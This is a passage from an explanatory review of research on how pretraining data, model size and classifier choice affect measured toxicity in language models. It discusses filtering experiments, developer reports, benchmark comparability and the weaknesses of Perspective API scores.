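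### Related experiments since 2025

Later studies of related ideas have usually paired harmful text with an explanation, a warning or a refusal, so they are only indirect evidence about raw toxic text. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with harmful pretraining data sometimes improving a system's safety and sometimes reducing it.

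*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) extended the work of Maini and colleagues and involved several of the same researchers. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, far more than in the 4chan experiment. One model learned only from safe text. The others also learned from rewritten harmful text and refusals, starting at the beginning of training or when it was 20% or 60% complete.

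With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests most often, while those that started after 20% or 60% complied least. This supports the view that a model needs some contact with harmful subjects. But the safe-only model's pretraining data also contained no refusals, which may be why it did worst.

In the same experiments, probes of internal representations separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had warning tags from the start of training. Those models were also the safest when the generating program used the tags to choose between continuations, but not with ordinary sampling. A clearer representation therefore helped most when the correction made direct use of it.

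Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether a small amount of text late in pretraining changes the effect of later training. They trained six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model on another 500 million tokens each, using a different source for each copy. One source consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism or revisions of those answers. All six then had the same fine-tuning and the same DPO, again with UltraFeedback.

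After fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on extra web text, but by only 24.0 points in the copy trained on harmful scenarios and criticism. The result was consistent across three random seeds and also appeared in a second family of models. A copy trained on general discussions of values and rules for AI models gained little or no protection. The safety text also had to come last.

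This is good evidence that pretraining data can change how a model responds to later training, even when the models behave alike beforehand. It gives less support to adding raw 4chan posts, because the text that helped included criticism of the harmful material. It is also a reason to be cautious about Li and colleagues' DPO result, since preference data from the same source lowered toxicity in their experiment but weakened refusals in this one.

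Toxic examples can also help during fine-tuning if the training prompt asks for them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on toxic and persuasive replies from Reddit, using prompts that asked for a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five prompt wordings led to less harassment in later output than a baseline method, and stronger wordings worked better. Like labelling in pretraining, the prompt lets the model link toxic replies to a particular request instead of learning them as its normal way of writing.

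### Toxicity and dangerous knowledge

The case for keeping harmful text is much weaker for specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering out text related to biological threats made models with 6.9 billion parameters resist up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. The paper also tested variants of a filtered model from Maini and colleagues, but these variants did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models.

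*Deep Ignorance* speculates that the two kinds of filter target different things. Toxicity is a tendency to behave in a certain way and needs no precise information. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing them leaves a gap that is hard to fill. If so, this would explain why adding bad text might help with insults but not with weapons.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical words and phrases from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more of the others. This conflicts with the reasoning behind the 4chan experiment,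 which implies that the filtered model should have been harder to control.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones to identify medical text. In support of this, they found that filtered models could identify medical text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Relying on unfamiliar words would not work for toxicity, because most toxic text consists of ordinary words that the model has seen in harmless contexts. A model trained without toxic text must make a similarly fine distinction when it reads a polite sentence that insults an ethnic group.

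### When the correction fails

A developer who adds toxic text has to rely on the correction that follows. Without it, the 10% model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, about 50% higher than the clean model. As with labels, anyone who downloads a model can switch off steering or leave out a prompt. Preference optimisation is harder to remove because it changes the parameters. But Li and colleagues themselves cite research showing that people can override it, and that even fine-tuning done without harmful intent can undo much of a model's safety training.

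If post-training only bypasses toxic behaviour, adding toxic text makes the model more toxic whenever the bypass fails. Maini and colleagues argued that developers should make the base model safe rather than rely on correcting it afterwards, because risks absorbed early in pretraining are very hard to remove later. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* likewise criticises current methods for hiding toxic capabilities rather than removing them, and proposes erasing the internal representations that the 4chan experiment set out to strengthen.

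Filtering does not protect a model permanently either. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, reports that fine-tuning eroded the safety gained by removing unsafe images from the training data. To choose between the two approaches, a developer would need to correct a filtered model and a model trained with added toxic text in the same way, fine-tune both on harmless data, and compare their toxicity. Li and colleagues do not report testing their corrected models after further fine-tuning.

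## What developers' reports show about data, scale and toxicity

Most controlled experiments on toxic training data have used small models. Prabhumoye and colleagues used models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, but most others used models below 2 billion. Developers have also published toxicity figures for much larger models, some with hundreds of billions of parameters. If models became far more toxic as they grew, whatever their training text, these experiments would be a poor guide to commercial systems. The developers' reports contain some evidence on whether this happens, but few of them compare models that differ only in size or only in data.

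A larger model could be more or less toxic than a small one trained on the same text, because it imitates that text more accurately. It will write more insults if the small model writes too few because it never learned how people use them, and fewer if the small model writes them where people would not.

### Six sizes of model at DeepMind

In 2021, DeepMind trained six models with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters on its own MassiveText corpus. The largest, Gopher, gave the family its name. DeepMind compared the six with a 1.4-billion-parameter model it had trained on C4, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages linked from Reddit. For each model, DeepMind used Perspective API to score 25,000 unprompted samples and 25 continuations for each of about 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the probability of toxicity, based on 25 samples in each case.

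| Training data | Parameters | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1.4 billion | 12% | 87% | 37% |
| MassiveText | 44 million | 20% | 85% | 37% |
| MassiveText | 117 million | 20% | 88% | 41% |
| MassiveText | 417 million | 20% | 90% | 44% |
| MassiveText | 1.4 billion | 19% | 91% | 44% |
| MassiveText | 7.1 billion | 13% | 87% | 36% |
| MassiveText | 280 billion | 15% | 89% | 38% |
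| GPT-2's web pages | 1.5 billion | 42% | 92% | 48% |

The researchers concluded that the choice of training data has a large effect on toxicity, "likely larger than that of scale". The unprompted results support this best. The three models with about 1.5 billion parameters range from 12% to 42%, depending on their data, while the MassiveText models range only from 13% to 20%, even though the largest has over 6,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

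The results with prompts are less clear. On non-toxic prompts, the corpus made a difference of 11 points and model size a difference of 8. On toxic prompts, the corpus made a difference of 5 points and size 6, though every model scored so high that neither had much room to show an effect. The researchers stated that the C4 model was less toxic than all the MassiveText models, but in their own figures the 44-million-parameter MassiveText model was slightly less toxic on toxic prompts, and the 7.1-billion-parameter one was slightly less toxic on non-toxic prompts.

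Most of the evidence that data matters more than size comes from GPT-2, which another company built, so it differs from the DeepMind models in more than its data. Without GPT-2, the remaining comparison of data is between a model trained on C4 and one trained on MassiveText, both with 1.4 billion parameters. Their unprompted toxicity differs by 7 points, the same as the range across all six model sizes. The table therefore supports the claim that data matters at least as much as size, but not that it matters much more.

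Without a prompt, none of the MassiveText models amplified the toxicity of their training text. About 0.8% of the training text scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 0.6% of samples from the smallest model and 0.4% from the largest. Part of the difference may be due to DeepMind's use of nucleus sampling, which never draws the least probable tokens, and rare insults are often among them.

### Why larger models follow the prompt more closely

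Size had a clearer effect on how models responded to toxic prompts. DeepMind found that more toxic prompts raised the average toxicity score of the continuations in every model, but raised it more in larger models. The effect of size levelled off at about 7 billion parameters.

This can happen without any change in how much toxic text a model writes overall. Suppose people follow hostile openings with toxic text 10% of the time and mild openings 1% of the time. A tiny model that can't tell the two apart would learn the average, which is 5.5% if they are equally common. A large model would learn each rate separately. The two models would still produce the same amount of toxic text when tested on equal numbers of hostile and mild openings.

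The usual metric, however, would make the two models look very different. With 25 continuations per prompt, the tiny model would have a toxicity probability of 76% on both kinds of prompt, while the large one would have 93% on hostile prompts and 22% on mild ones. A study would therefore find larger models more toxic if it used only hostile prompts, and less toxic if it used only mild ones.

Larger models were also better at recognising toxic text. DeepMind's researchers gave each model 20 labelled comments and asked it to classify others. The smaller models did no better than guessing, while Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76. This may be why a larger model responds to toxic text with toxic text.

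The same sensitivity to context should make a larger model better at following an instruction to be polite. DeepMind's researchers tested this by putting a description of a respectful, inclusive assistant before a conversation. With this description, toxicity fell slightly as the models grew, except on the most toxic prompts.

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, contains a result that conflicts with this. Its developers generated one continuation for each of the roughly 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, always choosing the most probable token. They then repeated the test, beginning each prompt with a sentence that asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion. The table gives the average toxicity scores.

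| Parameters | Prompt only | With polite instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| 13 billion | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 33 billion | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| 65 billion | 0.128 | 0.141 |

The report describes toxicity as increasing with size. Without the instruction, though, the three smaller models are almost equally toxic, so the increase comes entirely from the largest one. The instruction made the three smaller models less toxic and the largest more toxic. The report doesn't explain why. Since these are base models, they may have treated the instruction as text to continue, and a single sentence gives a model much less context than DeepMind's long description of an assistant.

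### Different sizes trained on the same data

DeepMind followed Gopher with Chinchilla, a model a quarter of its size trained on about four times as much text, from the same sources in slightly different proportions. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compares 25,000 unprompted samples from each model. The average toxicity score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a difference the paper calls negligible. Chinchilla predicts ordinary text better than Gopher, so a better model of the same data isn't necessarily more toxic. The paper doesn't compare the two models' toxicity on prompted text, where DeepMind had found the clearest effect of size.

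*LLaMA* suggests that toxicity may increase with size only within a family of models. Gopher is larger than Chinchilla but less capable, so comparing the two by parameter count may be misleading.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* tests this idea with Pythia, a set of open models that differ in size but share the same training data and settings. The researchers gave each model 5,000 English prompts and scored 10 continuations of each. Average toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. The models with at least 1 billion parameters scored at least 0.3 standard deviations higher than the smallest model (70 million parameters), which is a modest difference. The paper's explanation is that toxic language is rare in the training text, so very small models fail to learn it.

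Across base models from different families, however, size barely predicted toxicity. The correlation between parameter count and the toxicity of a continuation was 0.015, so size accounted for about 0.02% of the variation. The correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation was 0.65, or about 42% of the variation. The weak correlation with size across families may explain why earlier studies disagreed about its effect. The LLaMA developers saw toxicity increase with size within one family, while Gehman and colleagues, who compared five models with different training data, found that larger models were not necessarily more toxic.

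The Gopher and Pythia results both suggest that the effect of model size on toxicity levels off below 10 billion parameters. If so, experiments with models of 1 or 2 billion parameters should be a reasonable guide to the toxicity of larger base models. Experiments with much smaller models, such as the 124-million-parameter ones that Korbak and colleagues trained, are more likely to underestimate it.

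BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of the open multilingual model BLOOM, also became more toxic with size. In the languages with the least available text, its average toxicity score was 0.163 with 560 million parameters and 0.222 with 7.1 billion. But the smallest model's continuations averaged only 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and *PolygloToxicityPrompts* suggests that its score was low because it wrote short, poor text.

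Prabhumoye and colleagues varied both model size and training data in their experiments. Replacing about 4% of the training samples with non-toxic ones lowered the probability of toxicity by 5 to 7 points at every size, while a 23-fold increase in model size changed it by no more than 3 points.

The benefit of filtering also grew slightly with model size, from 5 points in the smallest model to 7 in the largest. A difference this small between single training runs may be due to chance. But if larger models reproduce the patterns in their data more accurately, data choice should matter more as models grow, and small experiments would underestimate its importance.

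### Similar sizes trained on different data

Meta built OPT-175B as an open replication of GPT-3, with the same number of parameters but different training data. *OPT* (2022) compares its toxicity with that of GPT-3 and of PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. Following the method Google had used for PaLM, Meta's researchers sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. OPT-175B was more toxic than both GPT-3 and PaLM.

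The researchers suspected that the training data was responsible, because one of its main sources was unmoderated discussion on Reddit. OPT-175B was also better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech. It had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for GPT-3, at classifying statements as racist, sexist or neither after seeing a few examples. Longpre and colleagues later found that models trained on more toxic text also generated more toxic text and were better at recognising it.

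The researchers acknowledge that their comparison with GPT-3 is imperfect because they could use that model only through OpenAI's online service, which may have added safety controls that the original model lacked. They also didn't train a version of OPT-175B without the Reddit text, so Reddit's role remains a plausible guess. OPT-175B is still good evidence that size alone doesn't determine toxicity.

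Google came close to a cleaner test of how data affects toxicity when it trained two versions of a smaller GLaM model, one on web pages that had passed a quality filter and the other on unfiltered pages. The developers reported that filtering improved performance on language tasks, but gave no toxicity results for the two versions. A toxicity comparison would have been useful because Longpre and colleagues found that a similar filter can make a model more toxic.

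### Why the published figures can't be ranked

Later reports mostly give toxicity figures for assistants, which makes the influence of pretraining even harder to see. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that OpenAI trained to predict text and then improved through post-training. According to Morrison Foerster's *GPT-4 Release*, a law firm's briefing on that report, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this drop came from the pretraining data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an assessment of the company's disclosures about GPT-4, found no breakdown of the data.

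*Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), the report on Google's first Gemma models, gives average scores on two benchmarks for assistants with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. It says Google filtered the pretraining data to reduce risks, but it gives few details. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives scores on the same benchmarks for three larger or newer models.

| Model | Test | Result | Pretraining data |
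|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 280 billion | 10,000 prompts, 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens | Probability of toxicity 89% on toxic prompts, 38% on non-toxic prompts | MassiveText |
| GLaM | 10,000 prompts, 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens | Chart | Includes quality-filtered web pages |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 25,000 samples without a prompt | Average score 0.087 | Nearly the same as Gopher's |
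| OPT-175B | 10,000 prompts, 25 continuations of 20 tokens | Chart | Includes unmoderated Reddit discussions |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | About 100,000 prompts, one continuation each | Average score 0.128 | Public sources, mostly from the web |
| GPT-4 | RealToxicityPrompts, after post-training | 0.73% of outputs toxic | Undisclosed |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion | RealToxicityPrompts, after post-training | Average score 8.04, apparently out of 100 | Filtered, with few details |

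Very few of these rows can be compared. Gopher and Chinchilla can be compared only on the separate test that DeepMind ran on both. OPT-175B can be compared with GPT-3 and PaLM because its developers plotted all three together. The GLaM and Gopher tests are similar, but GLaM's developers used a different sampling method and scored empty continuations as zero.

*LLaMA* compares toxicity scores that measure different things. It describes its average scores as comparable to Chinchilla's 0.087, while warning that the two reports used different sampling methods, numbers of prompts and versions of Perspective API. DeepMind's figure also comes from text that Chinchilla wrote without a prompt, whereas Meta's researchers used a benchmark that deliberately includes thousands of toxic prompts, so a model with the same tendencies as Chinchilla would probably score higher on Meta's test.

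Results for a single model can also change between reports. DeepMind first reported an average toxicity score of 0.075 for Gopher's unprompted text, but later reported 0.081 when comparing it with Chinchilla, which scored 0.087. Both tests used 25,000 samples, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. The change is as large as the gap between the two models in the later comparison, so using Gopher's original score would double that gap.

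DeepMind's table gives the C4 model a 37% probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts. Welbl and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had reported 44% for a model of the same size that they trained on the same corpus. This 7-point gap is as large as the one between C4 and MassiveText at that size. Continuation length may have contributed, since Welbl and colleagues limited continuations to 20 tokens and the Gopher test allowed up to 100.

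Average scores can also mislead because most of the average can come from harmless text. In DeepMind's first test of Gopher, the average was 0.075, but only 0.4% of the samples scored above 0.5. Even if all of those had scored 1, they would have added only 0.004 to the average, so roughly 95% of it came from text below the usual cutoff for toxicity. A small change in an average may only mean that a model is writing about different subjects.

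This makes the Gemma scores hard to interpret, because they are all close to the score for Gopher's mostly harmless text. On RealToxicityPrompts, the averages for the three Gemma 2 models rose slightly with size, from 8.16 with 2.6 billion parameters to 8.84 with 27 billion. On ToxiGen, they fell from 48.3 to 38.4. In the first generation, toxicity increased with size on both benchmarks. Selective citation of these results could therefore support either the claim that size increases toxicity or the opposite claim.

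The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. In languages with plentiful text, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average toxicity score of six multilingual models, 0.197, but produced at least one toxic continuation for the smallest share of prompts, 26.4%. The smallest BLOOMZ model had the lowest average score, 0.142, but produced toxic text for a slightly larger share of prompts, 27.2%.

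### Running the same test on every model

Using one test for all models would remove many of these problems. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper on Stanford's HELM benchmark, describes such an attempt. HELM uses unaltered prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and reports each model's toxic fraction. Because the test is the same for every developer's model, differences in results can't come from the choice of prompts or metric.

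HELM still can't separate the effects of data and size, because it compares finished models that differ in both, and some have also had post-training. If one model produces half as much toxic text as another, the benchmark can't show which of these differences is responsible.

The same limitation applies to later comparisons. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on 1,200 of the most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and 1,200 non-toxic ones. On the non-toxic prompts, it reports a probability of toxicity as low as about 1%, compared with the 48% that Gehman and colleagues found for GPT-2. Both studies generated 25 continuations per prompt. The improvement is large, but OpenAI had changed nearly everything about its models in the meantime.

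*PolygloToxicityPrompts* covers 62 models and shows how much post-training can obscure the effects of pretraining. Two Pythia models had the highest average toxicity scores, at about 0.33, and a chat version of Llama 2 had the lowest, at 0.08. Base models averaged 0.28 and were clearly more toxic than post-trained ones. Among the post-trained models, the researchers found no consistent effect of size. Toxicity fell and then rose with size in Llama 2's chat models and did the reverse in another family, but all of these differences were small.

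By 2025, this kind of comparison no longer showed much difference between most assistants. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports low toxicity for most of the models it tested and no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones. Those models had presumably learned from quite different pretraining data, but their similar scores after post-training aren't evidence that the data had no effect, because the test may have been too easy to show one.

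### What developers measure instead

Developers increasingly measure whether an assistant complies with harmful requests. According to Morrison Foerster, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 already included two such measures alongside toxicity. GPT-4 responded to requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those about self-harm, 29% more often.

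The Gemma report shows why a developer might prefer such tests. Google had people compare answers from Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, a rival model of the same size, to about 400 prompts that tested basic safety rules. They preferred Gemma's answer 51.5% of the time and Mistral's 24.6%, and rated the rest as ties. But the two models had almost the same average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, 8.04 and 8.44, so the benchmark did not reflect the difference people saw in the answers.

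*Gemma 2* still includes both toxicity benchmarks but adds tests of dangerous capabilities. These cover hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. In one hacking test, the largest Gemma 2 model solved 34 of 76 challenges. Unlike toxicity tests, which measure a model's propensity to write something nobody asked for, these tests measure what it can do when asked.

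Automated safety classifiers can't fully replace toxicity scores either. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* compares Perspective API with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to detect unsafe requests and answers. The scores mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.78, but Perspective API was better at detecting open abuse and slurs, while Llama Guard found subtler kinds of unsafe text. A company that reports only policy violations could therefore miss an increase in ordinary rudeness.

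The newer measures are less useful than the older ones for studying pretraining data. They test how well a finished product follows its developer's rules, and a base model has no such rules. A developer can publish a long safety report without giving any figure that an outsider could connect to the pretraining data.

### What open models make possible

Open models avoid this problem because anyone can test them without waiting for the developer. Comparing the Pythia models already shows the effect of changing only size. The OLMo models are more useful for studying data because their developers have published the training text as well as checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

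*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) shows how researchers can use a developer's checkpoints and training data. The researchers continued training an unfinished checkpoint of OLMo 1B on its original data with toxic text added, then compared the result with the finished OLMo 1B. This is much cheaper than pretraining two models from scratch, because the original developers have already paid for most of the training and for the whole control model.

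The researchers wanted the model to learn to recognise toxic text without learning to write it. They used a classifier to score each sentence and changed how the model learned from the toxic ones. One version used the unlikelihood penalty that Korbak and colleagues had tested. Applying the penalty to text that was only possibly toxic made the model's general performance slightly worse, so the researchers restricted the penalty to text that was definitely toxic. This supports the idea that the very low threshold in Korbak and colleagues' experiments caused some of the damage they saw.

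Toxic text added to a half-trained checkpoint may not have the same effect as toxic text spread throughout the corpus, as it is in ordinary pretraining. Lu and colleagues found that text has a different effect when it comes at the end of training. Researchers could measure the effect of timing by adding the same text to an early and a late checkpoint and comparing the finished models.

### An experiment that would settle the question

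To separate the effects of data and size, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on several corpora and give every model the same test. The corpora should differ in how much toxic text they contain but otherwise be as similar as possible, and every model should process the same number of tokens. Prabhumoye and colleagues have done this with three sizes and two versions of one corpus, so the main task is to extend their design to a wider range of data.

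*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes a suitable way to analyse the results. Its researchers drew 25 responses to each prompt from models of various sizes and scored them with an open-source classifier. They then fitted a regression that estimated the effect of each model size while allowing for whether the prompt was toxic. Adding the corpus to that regression gives

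toxicity score = baseline + prompt effect + size effect + corpus effect + (size × corpus).

Comparing the size and corpus effects would show which matters more on average. The last term measures whether the effect of the corpus changes with size. If that effect grows with size, small experiments underestimate how much developers could achieve by changing their data. Because larger models follow the prompt more closely, the researchers should also let the effect of the prompt vary with size and include unprompted samples.

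Developers would also need to publish every sample, so that others could rescore the text with a different classifier. Anyone who wants to rescore old outputs with Perspective API will have to do so before it closes at the end of 2026.

Three corpora, four model sizes and two training runs for each combination would require 24 models. Longpre and colleagues trained 28, although each had only 1.5 billion parameters. If the effect of size does level off below 10 billion parameters, the largest models in the new experiment wouldn't have to be much bigger than 10 billion.

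## Whether the toxicity score measures toxicity

Nearly all the evidence linking training data to toxic output depends on a classifier, usually Perspective API. Comparisons between models can still be sound if the classifier makes the same errors on every model's output, but if it makes more errors on one model's output, the effect of the data may look larger or smaller than it is. Researchers can check for this by asking people to rate the same text.

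### Where people and the classifier agree

Welbl and colleagues ran such a check on models they had trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of C4. They showed annotators a prompt with a model's continuation and asked whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity. They counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, discarded "not sure", and averaged the results. High-scoring texts are rare in a detoxified model's output, so they included extra ones and weighted the ratings to correct for this.

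Methods that lowered the average Perspective score also lowered the average human rating, and the methods ranked in largely the same order on both measures. For the unfiltered model, people were also more likely to call higher-scoring texts toxic. A researcher who compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one can therefore expect the score to show correctly whether toxicity rose or fell.

Agreement on individual texts was weaker. The rank correlation between scores and human ratings, which would be 1 if both put the texts in the same order, was 0.49 for the unfiltered model. The correlation tended to be higher for longer texts. The standard benchmark stops each continuation after 20 tokens, which often leaves too little context for a judgement and can cut a word such as "assistant" down to "ass".

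The annotators also worked from an adapted version of Perspective's own instructions. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement with such labels shows only that the classifier follows its annotation scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity. They point out that Jigsaw's public definition describes a toxic comment as both rude and likely to make people leave, while its annotation scheme requires only one of the two. They also cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on social media, so toxic language doesn't always drive readers away.

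### How far people agree with each other

Welbl and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between people who rated the same text, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the ratings were shuffled among the texts. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose 20% of all ratings are "toxic". Two ratings picked at random would differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If two people rating the same text differ 16% of the time, alpha is 0.5.

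The annotators' agreement (alpha) was 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.48 across all models. They disagreed about neutral reports of crime, satire, quotations of toxic text, and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis. Better instructions might settle some of these cases, but people with the same instructions can still find different things offensive. A classifier can't agree closely with every annotator when the annotators disagree, so researchers should compare its scores with the average of several ratings.

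### False alarms in filtered models

The classifier did worst on text from the least toxic models. Annotators judged most of the texts from strongly detoxified models that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The rank correlation between the classifier's scores and the annotators' ratings fell from 0.49 for the model trained on unfiltered data to 0.30 for the one trained on the most strictly filtered data, and to 0.17 when Welbl and colleagues filtered that model's output as well.

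Welbl and colleagues published seven high-scoring texts from models with both kinds of filter, including a description of a beer and an advertisement for music lessons. Five contain a word, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato" (a way of bowing a stringed instrument), that begins with the same four letters as a slur for Hispanic people. A sixth advertises music software with "Idiot" in its name. They don't explain the scores, but the classifier may have scored parts of ordinary words as slurs.

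The rarity of toxic text could also produce many false alarms. Jigsaw presents its scores as probabilities, and Welbl and colleagues describe them as calibrated. Hartmann and colleagues disagree. They report that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic, so the scores don't give the probability of toxicity in a real corpus. Suppose a score s is the correct probability for a text from that balanced dataset. If only a fraction p of a model's outputs are toxic, the probability for one of its outputs is

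sp / (sp + (1 − s)(1 − p)).

If a classifier is calibrated on data that is half toxic, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a 25% chance of toxicity when 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, but only about 6% when 2% are. Most high-scoring texts from a detoxified model could therefore be harmless even if the classifier had no bias against particular words.

False alarms can also make filtering look less effective than it is. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 0.5% of harmless ones, and filtering cuts the true share of toxic output from 5% to 0.2%. The share of flagged output falls from 5.0% to 0.7%, so the measured reduction is sevenfold when the real one is 25-fold. About three-quarters of the texts still flagged are harmless, so a developer who kept trying to lower the score would mostly be removing harmless text.

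Much of that text is likely to mention minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false alarms and 34% unclear. The filtered model may not have mentioned gay people more often. An 86% drop in the number of flagged texts would raise the share containing "gay" from 4.1% to 30.2% even if the number containing it stayed the same.

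Classifier scores can also differ between dialects when human ratings don't. Welbl and colleagues prompted models with tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English, then had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. The two measures in the table are on different scales, so the dialects can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Dialect of the prompt | Probability of toxicity, by classifier | Average human rating |
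|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | African-American English | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered | White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Most strictly filtered | African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Most strictly filtered | White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The classifier scored both models' text as more toxic after prompts in African-American English. Human raters found almost no difference, although the standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04 in their ratings could hide a small one. The classifier's bias therefore affects the measurement of toxicity, in addition to the loss of minority language that filtering causes.

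### Circular evaluation

Many experiments use the same classifier to change the training data and to measure the result. Longpre and colleagues filtered their corpora with Perspective API and scored the models' output with it. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify for both. A model can then get a lower score by producing less of the text the classifier flags, whether or not that text is toxic.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts before and after its developer filters the training data:

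| Kind of text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open insults, which the classifier flags | 20 | 4 |
| Polite attacks on a minority, which it misses | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless mentions of a minority, which it flags | 10 | 2 |
| **Toxic according to the classifier** | 30 | 6 |
| **Toxic according to people** | 40 | 24 |

The score shows an 80% reduction in toxic text, but the real reduction is 40%. The filter removed the text that the classifier flags and left the text it misses, so the same classifier can't detect the mistake. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using one classifier for both filtering and scoring hides errors in both, because a model that shares the classifier's bias will do well on the classifier's test. They acknowledge in their position paper that they did not measure the size of this effect.

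Welbl and colleagues provide a rough test of circularity. They filtered the training data with Perspective API because it matched their automatic evaluation most closely, and they also had a separate classifier trained on news-site comments. Under the strictest data filter, Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while the separate classifier's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54, which is what circularity would produce. But circularity alone can't also explain what happened when they used the separate classifier to filter the output of the model trained on unfiltered data. That classifier's correlation rose slightly, to 0.62, and Perspective's fell to 0.35.

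Circularity doesn't fully explain the link between data and output, which also appears in experiments that didn't use toxicity scores to select data. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts, chosen by source, to the training data made base models more toxic. Longpre and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist, which doesn't use Perspective API, also reduced toxic generation. Circularity is therefore more of a problem for measuring the size of the effect than for establishing that it exists. It is most serious when comparing a filter that uses the evaluating classifier with a method that doesn't.

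Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that its documentation does not mention. This would hardly matter for a 20-token continuation, but if a researcher submitted a whole web page, the classifier would have scored only roughly the first paragraph. A page with abuse further down could therefore have passed even a strict filter.

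### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API several times without giving the models version numbers, and said it could not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in February 2023 by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020. The number of prompts with a score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a 49% reduction, although their counts give 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

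In the other direction, 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, which is 0.3% of those that were originally non-toxic. *Aya Model* (2024), the report on a multilingual model, found that 0.3% of its supposedly non-toxic English prompts scored as toxic, and it also attributed this to changes in Perspective API.

The same change lowers models' scores. In a summary of the work, Pozzobon and colleagues report that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.75 in 2020 and 0.62 when they rescored the same continuations. A newer model could therefore appear safer than GPT-3 without writing less toxic text. Scores could also change quickly. For one detoxification method, the figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% although the original results were only a few months old.

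Rescoring only the continuations creates another error. Many studies scored new continuations with the current classifier but kept the 2020 labels that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the toxicity figures rose, especially for toxic prompts. Only about half as many prompts counted as toxic under the newer scores, and those were presumably the most provocative. Studies that mixed old labels with new scores would therefore have made their models look less toxic.

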